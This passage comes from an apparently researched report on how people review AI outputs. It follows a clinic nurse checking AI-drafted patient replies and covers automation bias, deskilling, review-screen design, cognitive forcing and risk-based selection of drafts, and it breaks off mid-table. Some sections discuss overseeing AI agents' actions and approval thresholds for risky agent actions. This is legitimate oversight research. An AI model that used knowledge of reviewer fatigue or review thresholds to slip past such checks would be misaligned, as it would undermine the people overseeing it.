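Wrong advice from people can be just as misleading. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Asking a colleague to confirm a doubtful draft therefore helps only if the colleague looks at the evidence, because a confident "looks fine" can also mislead the nurse.

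### Lay people judging medical and legal advice

People with no medical training are better than chance at spotting bad medical advice, at least on familiar complaints. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. Of the 15 conversations, ten gave accurate advice and five gave inaccurate advice.

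Across all answers, participants called the inaccurate advice inaccurate 58% of the time and the accurate advice inaccurate 14% of the time. If these are treated as a detection rate and a false rejection rate, d′ is about 1.3, not far below the nurse's 1.53 in the clinic example. But the researchers decided what was accurate without asking a clinician, and they showed everyone the conversations in the same order. None of the errors depended on a patient's record, unlike the error in the ibuprofen reply.

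The average also covers large differences between symptoms. The bad advice was recognised by 77% of participants for heartburn, but by only 42% for chest pain and 42% for a headache with disturbed vision. Participants' trust in the advice didn't vary with how highly they rated their own health literacy or whether they had used a chatbot for medical advice before, so a clinic shouldn't choose a lay reviewer on either basis.

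*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found that lay people were much worse at this. It used answers from GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's, to real questions patients had sent to doctors online. Participants called 95% of the highly accurate AI answers valid, but also 87% of those physicians had rated as less accurate. They accepted only 81% of the answers written by doctors. In the terms used for the nurse, their detection rate was 13% and their false rejection rate 5%, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. The questions were harder in this study, which may explain the gap between the two. One was whether medical marijuana interacts with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker, which few people could judge from experience.

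*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports that people were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI than from a lawyer when they didn't know the source. The AI's advice was harder to read, and the researchers suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. The experiments measured willingness to act, not how many legal errors a lay reviewer would catch.

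### Good advice that reviewers reject

Reviewers also lose accuracy by rejecting correct advice, which can help non-specialists a lot. Liu and colleagues describe a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made accurate decisions ten times as likely. That figure only makes sense as a change in odds, which would raise someone from 50% accuracy to about 91%. Wrong advice lowered accuracy below the professionals' level without AI. In the Spanish consultations, doctors with AI had the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without it, although the doctors without AI couldn't look anything up.

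Several trials suggest that doctors benefit much less from AI than they could. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on complex cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first impression or dismissed good suggestions, but the trial didn't measure which.

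Experts can also judge an answer more harshly when they know it comes from an AI. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, three physicians who were told the source of each answer rated the AI's answers well below the doctors'. Six other physicians who didn't know the source rated the two about equally. With so few raters, the difference could partly reflect who was in each group.

An essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, as described by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI working together, so human oversight could make care worse. This is Bainbridge's problem of supervising a machine that does the job better than its supervisor, and it applies mainly to errors that take subject knowledge to catch. A reviewer who knows less than the AI about drug reactions can still notice that a draft gives the wrong appointment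 date, and may do more good by correcting errors like that than by second-guessing the medical content.

### Whether training in AI helps

All 44 doctors in the trial with deliberate errors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically, but the errors still misled them. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course reduced the errors' effect.

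Training may help people get more out of good advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in which 58 doctors who had taken AI training completed a similar set of cases. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The groups took about the same time per case, and the model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who used it. The training may not explain why these doctors benefited from AI when those in Goh and colleagues' trial gained almost nothing from GPT-4. Doctors without AI scored 74% in that trial and 42.6% in this one, so the doctors, cases or scoring must have differed a great deal. A proper test would assign the training at random.

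People given a simple warning that the AI makes mistakes are somewhat more likely to say they noticed errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of warned participants later reported detecting errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. Both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

Warnings about a particular case may be more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72 doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light rating each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The rating was based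 on the judgements of three other AI models, so it would not flag an error that all three shared.

A general course can teach reviewers that an AI invents facts, but it won't teach the receptionist that ibuprofen and warfarin shouldn't be taken together. Most clinics would probably do better to start with an hour of training on the errors their own system makes and where to check for them. This is a judgement, because none of these trials compared the two kinds of training.

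### Losing the skill that checking needs

Reviewers who catch errors by working out the answer themselves need to keep the skill to do so. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly tested whether routine AI use weakens this skill. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

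The confidence interval for this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The review raises other objections. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and the fall could reflect the season, a longer trend or a change in which patients had a colonoscopy without AI. Three months is too short to show whether a loss lasts. The endoscopists may also have kept their skill but searched less hard once they were used to having help.

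While the AI is on, it can more than make up for such a loss of skill. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, also described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss would matter when the system is down, or when it fails to highlight a growth that the endoscopist would once have seen.

AI that highlights a growth is also easier to check than AI that gives a diagnosis. The endoscopist can look at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. When a draft explains away a symptom, the clinic's nurse is in effect checking a diagnosis, so she needs her unaided skill more than the endoscopists do.

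Liu and colleagues distinguish deskilling, in which experienced clinicians lose a skill, from "never-skilling", in which trainees rely on AI before they have developed it. The clinic's current nurse wrote replies for years before the software arrived. Her successor may start with the drafts and never learn what a complete answer about a sore knee contains, which would make omissions especially hard to notice.

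Nurses can keep up the skill without taking any extra time. Writing a reply by hand takes six minutes, and fully checking and editing an AI draft takes an average of 6.2 minutes, so a nurse who wrote ten of her 100 daily replies by hand would finish two minutes earlier.

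## Designing the review screen

A reviewer who knows enough to catch an error still has to find the evidence, and the screen can make that easier or harder. The research supports the view that an explanation of the AI's answer helps only if it lets reviewers spot a wrong answer with less effort than checking unaided. Designers often add explanations on the broader assumption that people will read them and notice mistakes.

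### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposed this principle to explain conflicting experimental results. One of its examples is a maze, where following a proposed route takes much less effort than finding one. Someone who sees only the proposed exit has to trust it, ignore it or solve the whole maze.

Most explanations in these experiments described how the AI reached its answer, for instance by marking the words that influenced it most. Such marks may help an engineer debug the system, but if the nurse sees that "sore knee" influenced the ibuprofen draft, she still doesn't know whether ibuprofen is safe for this patient.

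Fok and Weld listed 29 tests of explanations. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the pair also did better than either alone when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were public, so the pattern fits their principle but doesn't test it independently.

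The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are a more direct test. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance only where solving the maze unaided took the most work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* also suggests that many earlier explanations failed because they didn't make checking the AI much easier than doing the task. Guessing the calories in a photographed meal, for example, takes about as much effort as checking an AI's estimate for each ingredient and adding them up. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often don't make decisions more accurate.

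An easier check is useful only if it still finds errors. A persuasive explanation can reduce the effort of checking (c in the inequality for when reviewers check), but it can also reduce the chance that the check finds the error (d).

### Links from claims to sources

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared an explanation with the source itself. Participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each participant had one of three aids:

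- the full article
- the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer
- a language model's written explanation of the answer.

People given the three paragraphs judged the answers faster than people given the full article, and about as accurately. People given the written explanation were also fast, but they trusted the AI too much and caught fewer errors. Participants' confidence stayed high in both cases, so they would not have noticed that the explanation was making their checks worse.

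The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, but when an answer was wrong, it sometimes said why. Explanations that gave the evidence for and against an answer might do less harm. For complicated answers, such as a study's main finding, Irons and colleagues suggest that reviewers may judge more accurately with the full article than with the paragraphs.

A link also doesn't prove that the source supports the claim. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations in answers from ten AI models that search the web, and found that 30.6% distorted the source and 27.1% led to a source unsuitable for the subject. A clinic can avoid most unsuitable sources by allowing links only to the patient's record and its own guidance, but the AI could still misreport them. The screen should therefore show the relevant passage next to the claim. Reviewers can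 easily take a small numbered link as reassurance without opening it.

More detailed source links don't necessarily change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026) describes a screen that splits an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in research papers. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary source highlights, but they didn't edit their text differently. Each question took about 90 seconds to process. The clinic could avoid that wait by preparing the links before the nurse opens a draft.

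Linking a draft's claims to their sources has a larger weakness, as the ibuprofen reply shows. The clinic's guidance on painkillers may support every word of the draft, but the reply is dangerous because of the medication list, which the draft never mentions and so doesn't link to. A screen that links only the draft's claims could speed up the nurse's check while making the nurse more confident in a dangerous reply.

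### Highlights and stated confidence

In the maze experiments, highlighting worked best. Nobody accepted a wrong exit when the route turned blue at a wall. In another version, 16 people saw a route that stopped at the wall. They accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only a suggestion, but more than those who saw the blue route. Both designs depended on software that could identify exactly where the AI had gone wrong, and a clinic with such software could use it to correct the draft.

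Real systems have to guess which parts are doubtful. *CARE* (2026) describes software that flags possible inventions and omissions in AI summaries of medical texts. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, tried it on benchmark tasks. Even with its help, they removed or rewrote only 56% of the invented sentences. The paper counts an omission as found whenever the software flagged it, whether or not the clinician responded, so this measure can't show how much the flags improved the clinicians' own checking.

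Highlights can also make the rest of a draft look safe. In breast screening, readers similarly missed more cancers when the AI had failed to mark them. A clinic that tests highlights should count the errors nurses miss in unmarked text as well as those they catch in marked text.

The AI's stated confidence provides no evidence about a claim, but the nurse can use it to decide which drafts need a closer look. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. The AI might well give the ibuprofen draft a high confidence score, because the advice is sound for most people with a sore knee.

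Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and reported that AI answers reduce overreliance when they express uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure", or include a critique of their own reasoning. Expressing high confidence can increase overreliance, as it did in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. The clinic should compare confidence scores with actual errors before displaying them. If drafts marked "95% sure" are wrong as often as those marked "70% sure", the scores will mislead the nurse.

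### Written reasoning for radiologists

Specialists may get more from an explanation, because they can compare its reasoning with what they know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

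| | Diagnosis alone | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's first diagnosis was correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed the AI when it was correct | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the text accompanying the diagnosis was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically distinguishable from zero (margin of error from 5.3 to 19.2 points).

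Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis alone. They also had better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate. Since GPT-4 outperformed every group of radiologists, a format could improve their results just by leading them to agree with GPT-4 more often.

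Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the AI being right. The step-by-step format still came out ahead in a statistical model that allowed for whether the AI was right. But its benefit was no longer significant when they kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy was then 94.0% with the step-by-step format, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. They point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the advice made the most difference.

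Radiologists rated the formats about equally helpful, so asking which they liked would not have revealed the danger of the list. The researchers suggest that five options seem complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. A clinic that gives its nurse three draft replies to choose from could have the same problem.

The experiment doesn't contradict Irons and colleagues' finding that written explanations hid errors. The radiologists had the scan in front of them and the training to check each step against it. The participants in the Irons study were reading about unfamiliar research, and those who got an explanation didn't have the article to check it against.

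### Records of what an agent did

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and many products show a record of them so people can check the work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested such records in three studies with 12 participants each. All participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and stores a written account and screenshots of its actions.

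The first study showed how a small error can be hard to spot in a long record. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. Participants found the records wordy and repetitive, and some doubted a step but decided not to check it.

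For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. One was a checklist of the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Short text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
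| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Participants ranked the checklist slightly above the linked text, and the flowchart well below both. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart made that judgement especially easy. But each summary was shown with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap in rankings.

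The third study compared the ordinary record with a redesigned screen that linked the checklist to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers on each screen, two of them wrong. The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages for the new and old screens, s is the standard deviation of the results, and J is a small-sample correction factor slightly below 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 41 seconds less on the new screen. That difference is 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.65 after the correction.

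| | Ordinary record | Redesigned screen | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when people found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new screen did not raise the detection rate. The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each screen. Accuracy rose slightly because, with the new screen, people accepted two correct answers that they had rejected when they used the ordinary record.

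Samples this small can reveal problems with a design, but they can't measure its effects precisely. The time saved on finding errors could be very large or zero, and some of the 13 judgements on each screen came from the same people. The interval for the effect on confidence barely excludes zero, and this is one of many comparisons in the study, so the result also needs repeating. The results don't rule out a useful gain in detection either. Researchers would need about 140 wrong answers per screen to show, by the usual standards, that a rise from 54% to 70% was unlikely to be due to chance.

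Still, the checklist's green ticks may explain the extra confidence. A tick appeared next to a requirement whenever the agent had recorded meeting it, even if the record was false, and the researchers suspect that these ticks reassured people. The clinic should avoid a tick labelled "medicines checked" if it means only that the AI reported checking them.

### Showing detail in stages

Participants in the agent studies wanted an overview with the option to see more detail. Staged detail like this keeps the screen short, but people may never open the part that contains the error, so the overview matters most. For the nurse, "four current medicines" would be a poor summary because she wouldn't see the word "warfarin" until she clicked. Listing the four names takes little more space.

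*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents detail in stages so that users see the evidence before the answer. The system answers questions about food, chemicals and disease. Users first see a summary of the facts it retrieved, and can then see how those facts connect and read sentences from the scientific papers. In an earlier trial with five students, an ordinary chat screen led people to fixate on the AI's answer and trust the tables next to it too readily.

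Six people with food-science experience tried the new system. They inspected the evidence before revealing the answer, and traced some discrepancies to how the system had interpreted a question. The researchers didn't compare participants' accuracy or speed across different screens. They pointed out that, whatever the layout, people can't check for a fact that is missing from both the evidence on the screen and their own knowledge.

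### Asking for a judgement first

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an AI's advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt routine decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with AI:

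- People made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

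| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who accepted the AI's choice from 64% to 48%. People given forcing still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly. Adding a confidence figure to the ordinary explanation when the AI was unsure also made no significant difference.

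Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72%. If the same differences applied to the clinic, where 5% of drafts are dangerous, forcing would fix about one more dangerous reply per 100 drafts and introduce about five mistakes into sound ones. The clinic would benefit if those mistakes were just needless rewrites, since a rewrite takes four minutes and a dangerous reply takes 2,000 minutes, but not if some of the rewrites were dangerous too.

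Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but their evidence is mainly correlational. Participants who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use the system, did worse when it was wrong. This may be because people who readily accept suggestions like any AI system and miss its errors, whatever the screen looks like. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary explanations, but their average ratings for willingness to use them (3.62 out of 5 versus 3.78) and trust (3.72 versus 3.91) did not differ significantly.

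The benefit may also depend on the reviewer. Among people who enjoy demanding thinking, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient, so the clinic has little reason to reserve forcing for nurses who enjoy demanding thinking.

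Later tests give mixed results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts. Showing them only part of an explanation, so that they had to work out the rest, reduced overreliance. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises this research, notes that partial solutions helped less than complete ones. It also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. People who don't enjoy effortful thinking benefited least.

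Showing advice early may also help. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if the doctors saw them before forming a first idea, but helped little afterwards. Requiring the nurse to make a first judgement protects her from a bad draft, but it may also make her stick to her own mistake when the draft is right.

### One draft on three screens

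The clinic could show the ibuprofen reply in three ways. The plain screen contains only the patient's question and the draft, so the nurse has to open the record and the guidance in other windows. The linked screen shows the source passage next to a claim when she clicks on that claim. It also always links to the patient's medicines and allergies, even if the draft doesn't mention them. The third screen adds a step before the draft appears, in which the nurse sees the question and the medication list and must make a first judgement of "routine", "needs caution" or "ask a doctor".

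These figures for a full check are illustrative, not measured:

| | Plain | Source links | Source links and first judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| First judgement | – | – | 40 s |
| Reading the question and draft | 120 s | 120 s | 120 s |
| Finding the evidence | 90 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Comparing it with the draft | 90 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Total per draft | 300 s | 200 s | 240 s |
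| 100 drafts, with 30 edits | 620 min | 453 min | 520 min |

Source links save 100 seconds and four clicks per draft, enough to fit 100 full checks into an eight-hour (480-minute) shift. The first judgement adds 40 seconds and two clicks per draft, which makes the day 40 minutes longer than the shift. If the nurse made a first judgement only on the 25 drafts about medicines, the day would take 470 minutes, leaving ten minutes for breaks and everything else.

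On the plain screen, she finds the warfarin only if she remembers to open the medication list. The fixed link makes that easier, but she can still skip it. When she has to make her own judgement first, she sees "warfarin" before she reads the draft's "yes", so the draft can't influence her choice. A receptionist would also see it but might still choose "routine".

The first judgement takes 67 minutes across 100 drafts. The clinic loses 2,000 staff minutes when a dangerous reply gets through, so the first judgement saves it time overall if the detection rate rises by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The nurse loses only 120 minutes, so the rate would have to rise by about 11 points to save her time. She may therefore start clicking "routine" without reading the list, and the clinic would have to compare her choices with the records to find out.

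## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

Even with source links, the nurse needs 453 of the 480 minutes in her shift to check and edit all 100 drafts. Selective review would free much of that time by sending her only some drafts, chosen by risk, by confidence or at random. She might also check a shorter queue more carefully. But the remaining drafts would go to patients unread, including any dangerous ones.

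### The procedure

Selective review has four steps:

1. Score every draft for risk.
2. Flag the drafts that score above a threshold and send them to the nurse.
3. Cap the number she has to check in a day.
4. Add a random sample of the unflagged drafts.

The score should combine the chance of an error with the harm it would do. A draft with a 1% chance of an error that would take up 2,000 minutes of the clinic's staff time loses 20 minutes on average. A draft with a 20% chance of giving the wrong opening hours, which would take up ten minutes, loses two minutes on average. The first draft should rank higher, although the second is much more likely to be wrong.

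*Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI-assisted work, ties the threshold to how busy the reviewer is, because time spent on one draft delays everything behind it. In the clinic's terms, a full check is worthwhile when

p > θ × t ÷ (d × L),

where p is the chance of a dangerous error, t the extra minutes a full check takes, d the amount it adds to the detection rate and L the clinic's loss in minutes. θ is the cost of one minute of the nurse's time. When nobody is waiting, θ is 1, and the original three-minute check gives the same 0.25% threshold as before. If each minute of checking costs four minutes because of delays elsewhere, the threshold rises to 1%. The model predicts that reviewers check a smaller share of drafts as the queue grows, so a clinic that leaves the threshold to the nurse may get the least checking on its busiest days.

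The clinic could instead decide how many drafts she can check and send her that many, starting with the riskiest. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) recommends doing this and measuring how many errors remain in the outputs nobody reviewed. It warns against choosing a risk score for its average performance across all possible numbers of reviews, because the clinic will use only one of those numbers.

Laboratories that examine cell samples for cancer already cap workloads. A US rule quoted by Roberson (2012) lets each person examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and forbids laboratories from treating that maximum as a target. Supervisors must also set a limit for each screener based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. Regulators allowed up to 200 slides with one image-assisted screening machine and 170 with another, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the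 numbers*.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that more accurate AI can't replace a cap, because output may grow as the error rate falls. If the clinic's system made half as many errors per draft but produced 200 drafts a day, the nurse would have twice as many drafts to read, and five would still be dangerous. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software, where AI agents can produce more code but reviewers have no more time. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes holding back any output above the cap until reviewers are free. Patients would then wait longer, so the clinic would need a second nurse on busy days.

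### One hundred drafts or thirty

Suppose the nurse catches 80% of the dangerous errors in the first 20 drafts she checks. Her detection rate then falls by one percentage point per draft until it reaches 20%, which is no better than a skim. If the five dangerous drafts are spread evenly through the queue, her average detection rate is

(20 × 0.80 + 60 × 0.495 + 20 × 0.20) ÷ 100 = 0.497.

She therefore catches about 2.5 of the five dangerous drafts. If she checks only 30 drafts, her average catch rate is 78%, and the number she catches depends on how many of the dangerous drafts the clinic has flagged.

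| Drafts the nurse checks | Dangerous drafts among them | Dangerous drafts caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, in the order they arrive | 5 | 2.5 |
| 30 flagged | 4 | 3.1 |
| 30 flagged | 3 | 2.3 |
| 30 flagged (4 of them dangerous), then the other 70 | 5 | 3.5 |

Checking 30 drafts beats checking all 100 only if the flags pick out at least 64% of the dangerous ones. The last row has the best result because the nurse sees the riskiest drafts while she is fresh. A clinic with enough staff time should therefore sort the queue by risk before considering leaving any drafts unread. If the nurse skims the other 70 drafts instead of fully checking them, she catches about 3.3 dangerous ones and finishes 93 minutes sooner.

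Whether the shorter queue is better also depends on how fast she tires. If her detection rate fell half as quickly, she would catch about 3.2 dangerous drafts whether she checked all 100 drafts or only 30 that included four dangerous ones. If her rate stayed at 80% all day, she would catch four by checking everything. The studies of Swedish advice-line nurses and English mammogram readers found little or no such decline, so a clinic shouldn't assume that reviewing less is safer.

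### Simulations of tired reviewers

Two studies from 2026 reach a similar result by also assuming that reviewers tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions that an AI agent might take on a computer, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block. Software gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, let low-scoring actions go ahead and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

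r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring.

| Actions reviewed before tiring (C) | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

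Reviewing every action was less safe than reviewing only some in all three cases, because harmless actions used up the reviewer's attention. Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, compared with 5% of the clinic's drafts, so the best shares of actions to review don't apply to the clinic.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained software to choose whether a person or an AI classifies each image, and to change its choices as the person tires. It bases each choice on the image and how many images the person has already classified. Training rewards correct answers and penalises sending the person too many or too few images. The software can therefore send a hard image to a fresh reviewer but leave an equally hard one to the AI later in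 the session.

The method was more accurate than four others that treat people's accuracy as constant, on all four image collections, regardless of the share of images the AI handled. But the reviewers were all simulated. Their accuracy rose briefly as they warmed up, then declined along an S-shaped curve. In one collection, it peaked at between 80% and 100% and could fall to between 40% and 50%, while the AI alone was right 65% of the time. Handing work back to the AI was bound to help once the reviewer became less accurate than the AI. The reviewers also made as many mistakes on easy images as on hard ones and could not recover during a session.

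The clinic also differs from the image task, where a tired person's wrong answer replaces an AI answer that may have been right. A tired nurse who checks a draft can still catch an error that would otherwise reach the patient. She does harm only if she introduces a mistake or has no energy left for a riskier draft.

Neither study measured a real fatigue curve, and nor did Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers.

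### Four ways to choose

| The nurse receives | What the clinic needs | Would she see the ibuprofen reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Every draft | Enough nurse time | Yes, but perhaps when she is tired |
| Drafts with high stakes | A list of risky topics, medicines and patients | Yes, if the list covers painkillers or warfarin |
| Drafts the AI is unsure about | A confidence score that is lower for wrong drafts | Possibly not, because the AI may be confident in it |
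| Drafts another model objects to | A model that makes different mistakes | Yes, if that model reads the medication list and spots the conflict |

Choosing by stakes is the easiest of the selective methods to explain and test. The clinic could flag every draft that mentions a medicine or is written for a patient who takes a blood thinner. These rules work even when the AI fails to detect its own error. However, they miss dangers that nobody thought to list, which could include the swollen lips caused by ramipril. Selecting mammograms for a second reader by their risk score involves the same trade-off.

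The clinic could also send the nurse only part of a draft. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) describes a system in which an AI rates several aspects of each case and a person rates only the few where human judgement would improve the final prediction most. The nurse might check the sentence about ibuprofen and skip the advice on resting the knee. This would save time, but a nurse who reads only that sentence can't notice that the reply leaves out when to seek urgent help.

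### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

Agarwal and colleagues directly tested choosing outputs for review by confidence in a fact-checking study. In the August 2026 version, 1,501 online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true.

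People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI predicted with certainty that it was true than when it gave even odds. But when the AI's prediction was confident, they would have been more accurate if they had always accepted it. They didn't follow these predictions often enough, mainly because they trusted their own findings too much. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

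The researchers used these results to predict which policy would work best, then tested five policies on another 2,000 people. The table also includes the AI working alone.

| Policy | Correct |
|---|---|
| People judge everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see a simplified estimate with three levels | 72.5% |
| AI judges everything | 73.3% |
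| AI judges when confident, and people judge the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI judges when confident, and people judge the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

The best policy gave people only the statements that the AI rated between 33% and 69% likely to be true, a little under half of the total. Compared with having people judge every statement with the AI's estimate in view, this raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain statements made no detectable difference.

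Agarwal and colleagues then calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to its estimates in the same way. With web access, the AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time. Giving people the 13.9% of statements where its confidence was lowest would raise accuracy to 86.7%, but having them judge every statement with the AI's help would lower it to 83.0%. When the researchers rechecked 20 of the model's remaining errors, they found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

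The clinic can divide the work by confidence, as in the experiment, but it can't use the same cut-offs. There, calling a true statement false was as bad as calling a false one true, and the best policy let the AI decide some statements on which it had almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Because the clinic counts a dangerous reply as a loss of 2,000 minutes, it would want a full check at a much lower risk.

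### How much review a confidence score saves

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much AI output a person would have to review to leave errors in no more than 1% of the items, starting with the lowest-confidence items. Four AI models did six document tasks from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund and reconciling account balances. Ahuja chose each confidence cut-off on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

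| | Plain tool | With citations and confidence | With a self-check added |
|---|---|---|---|
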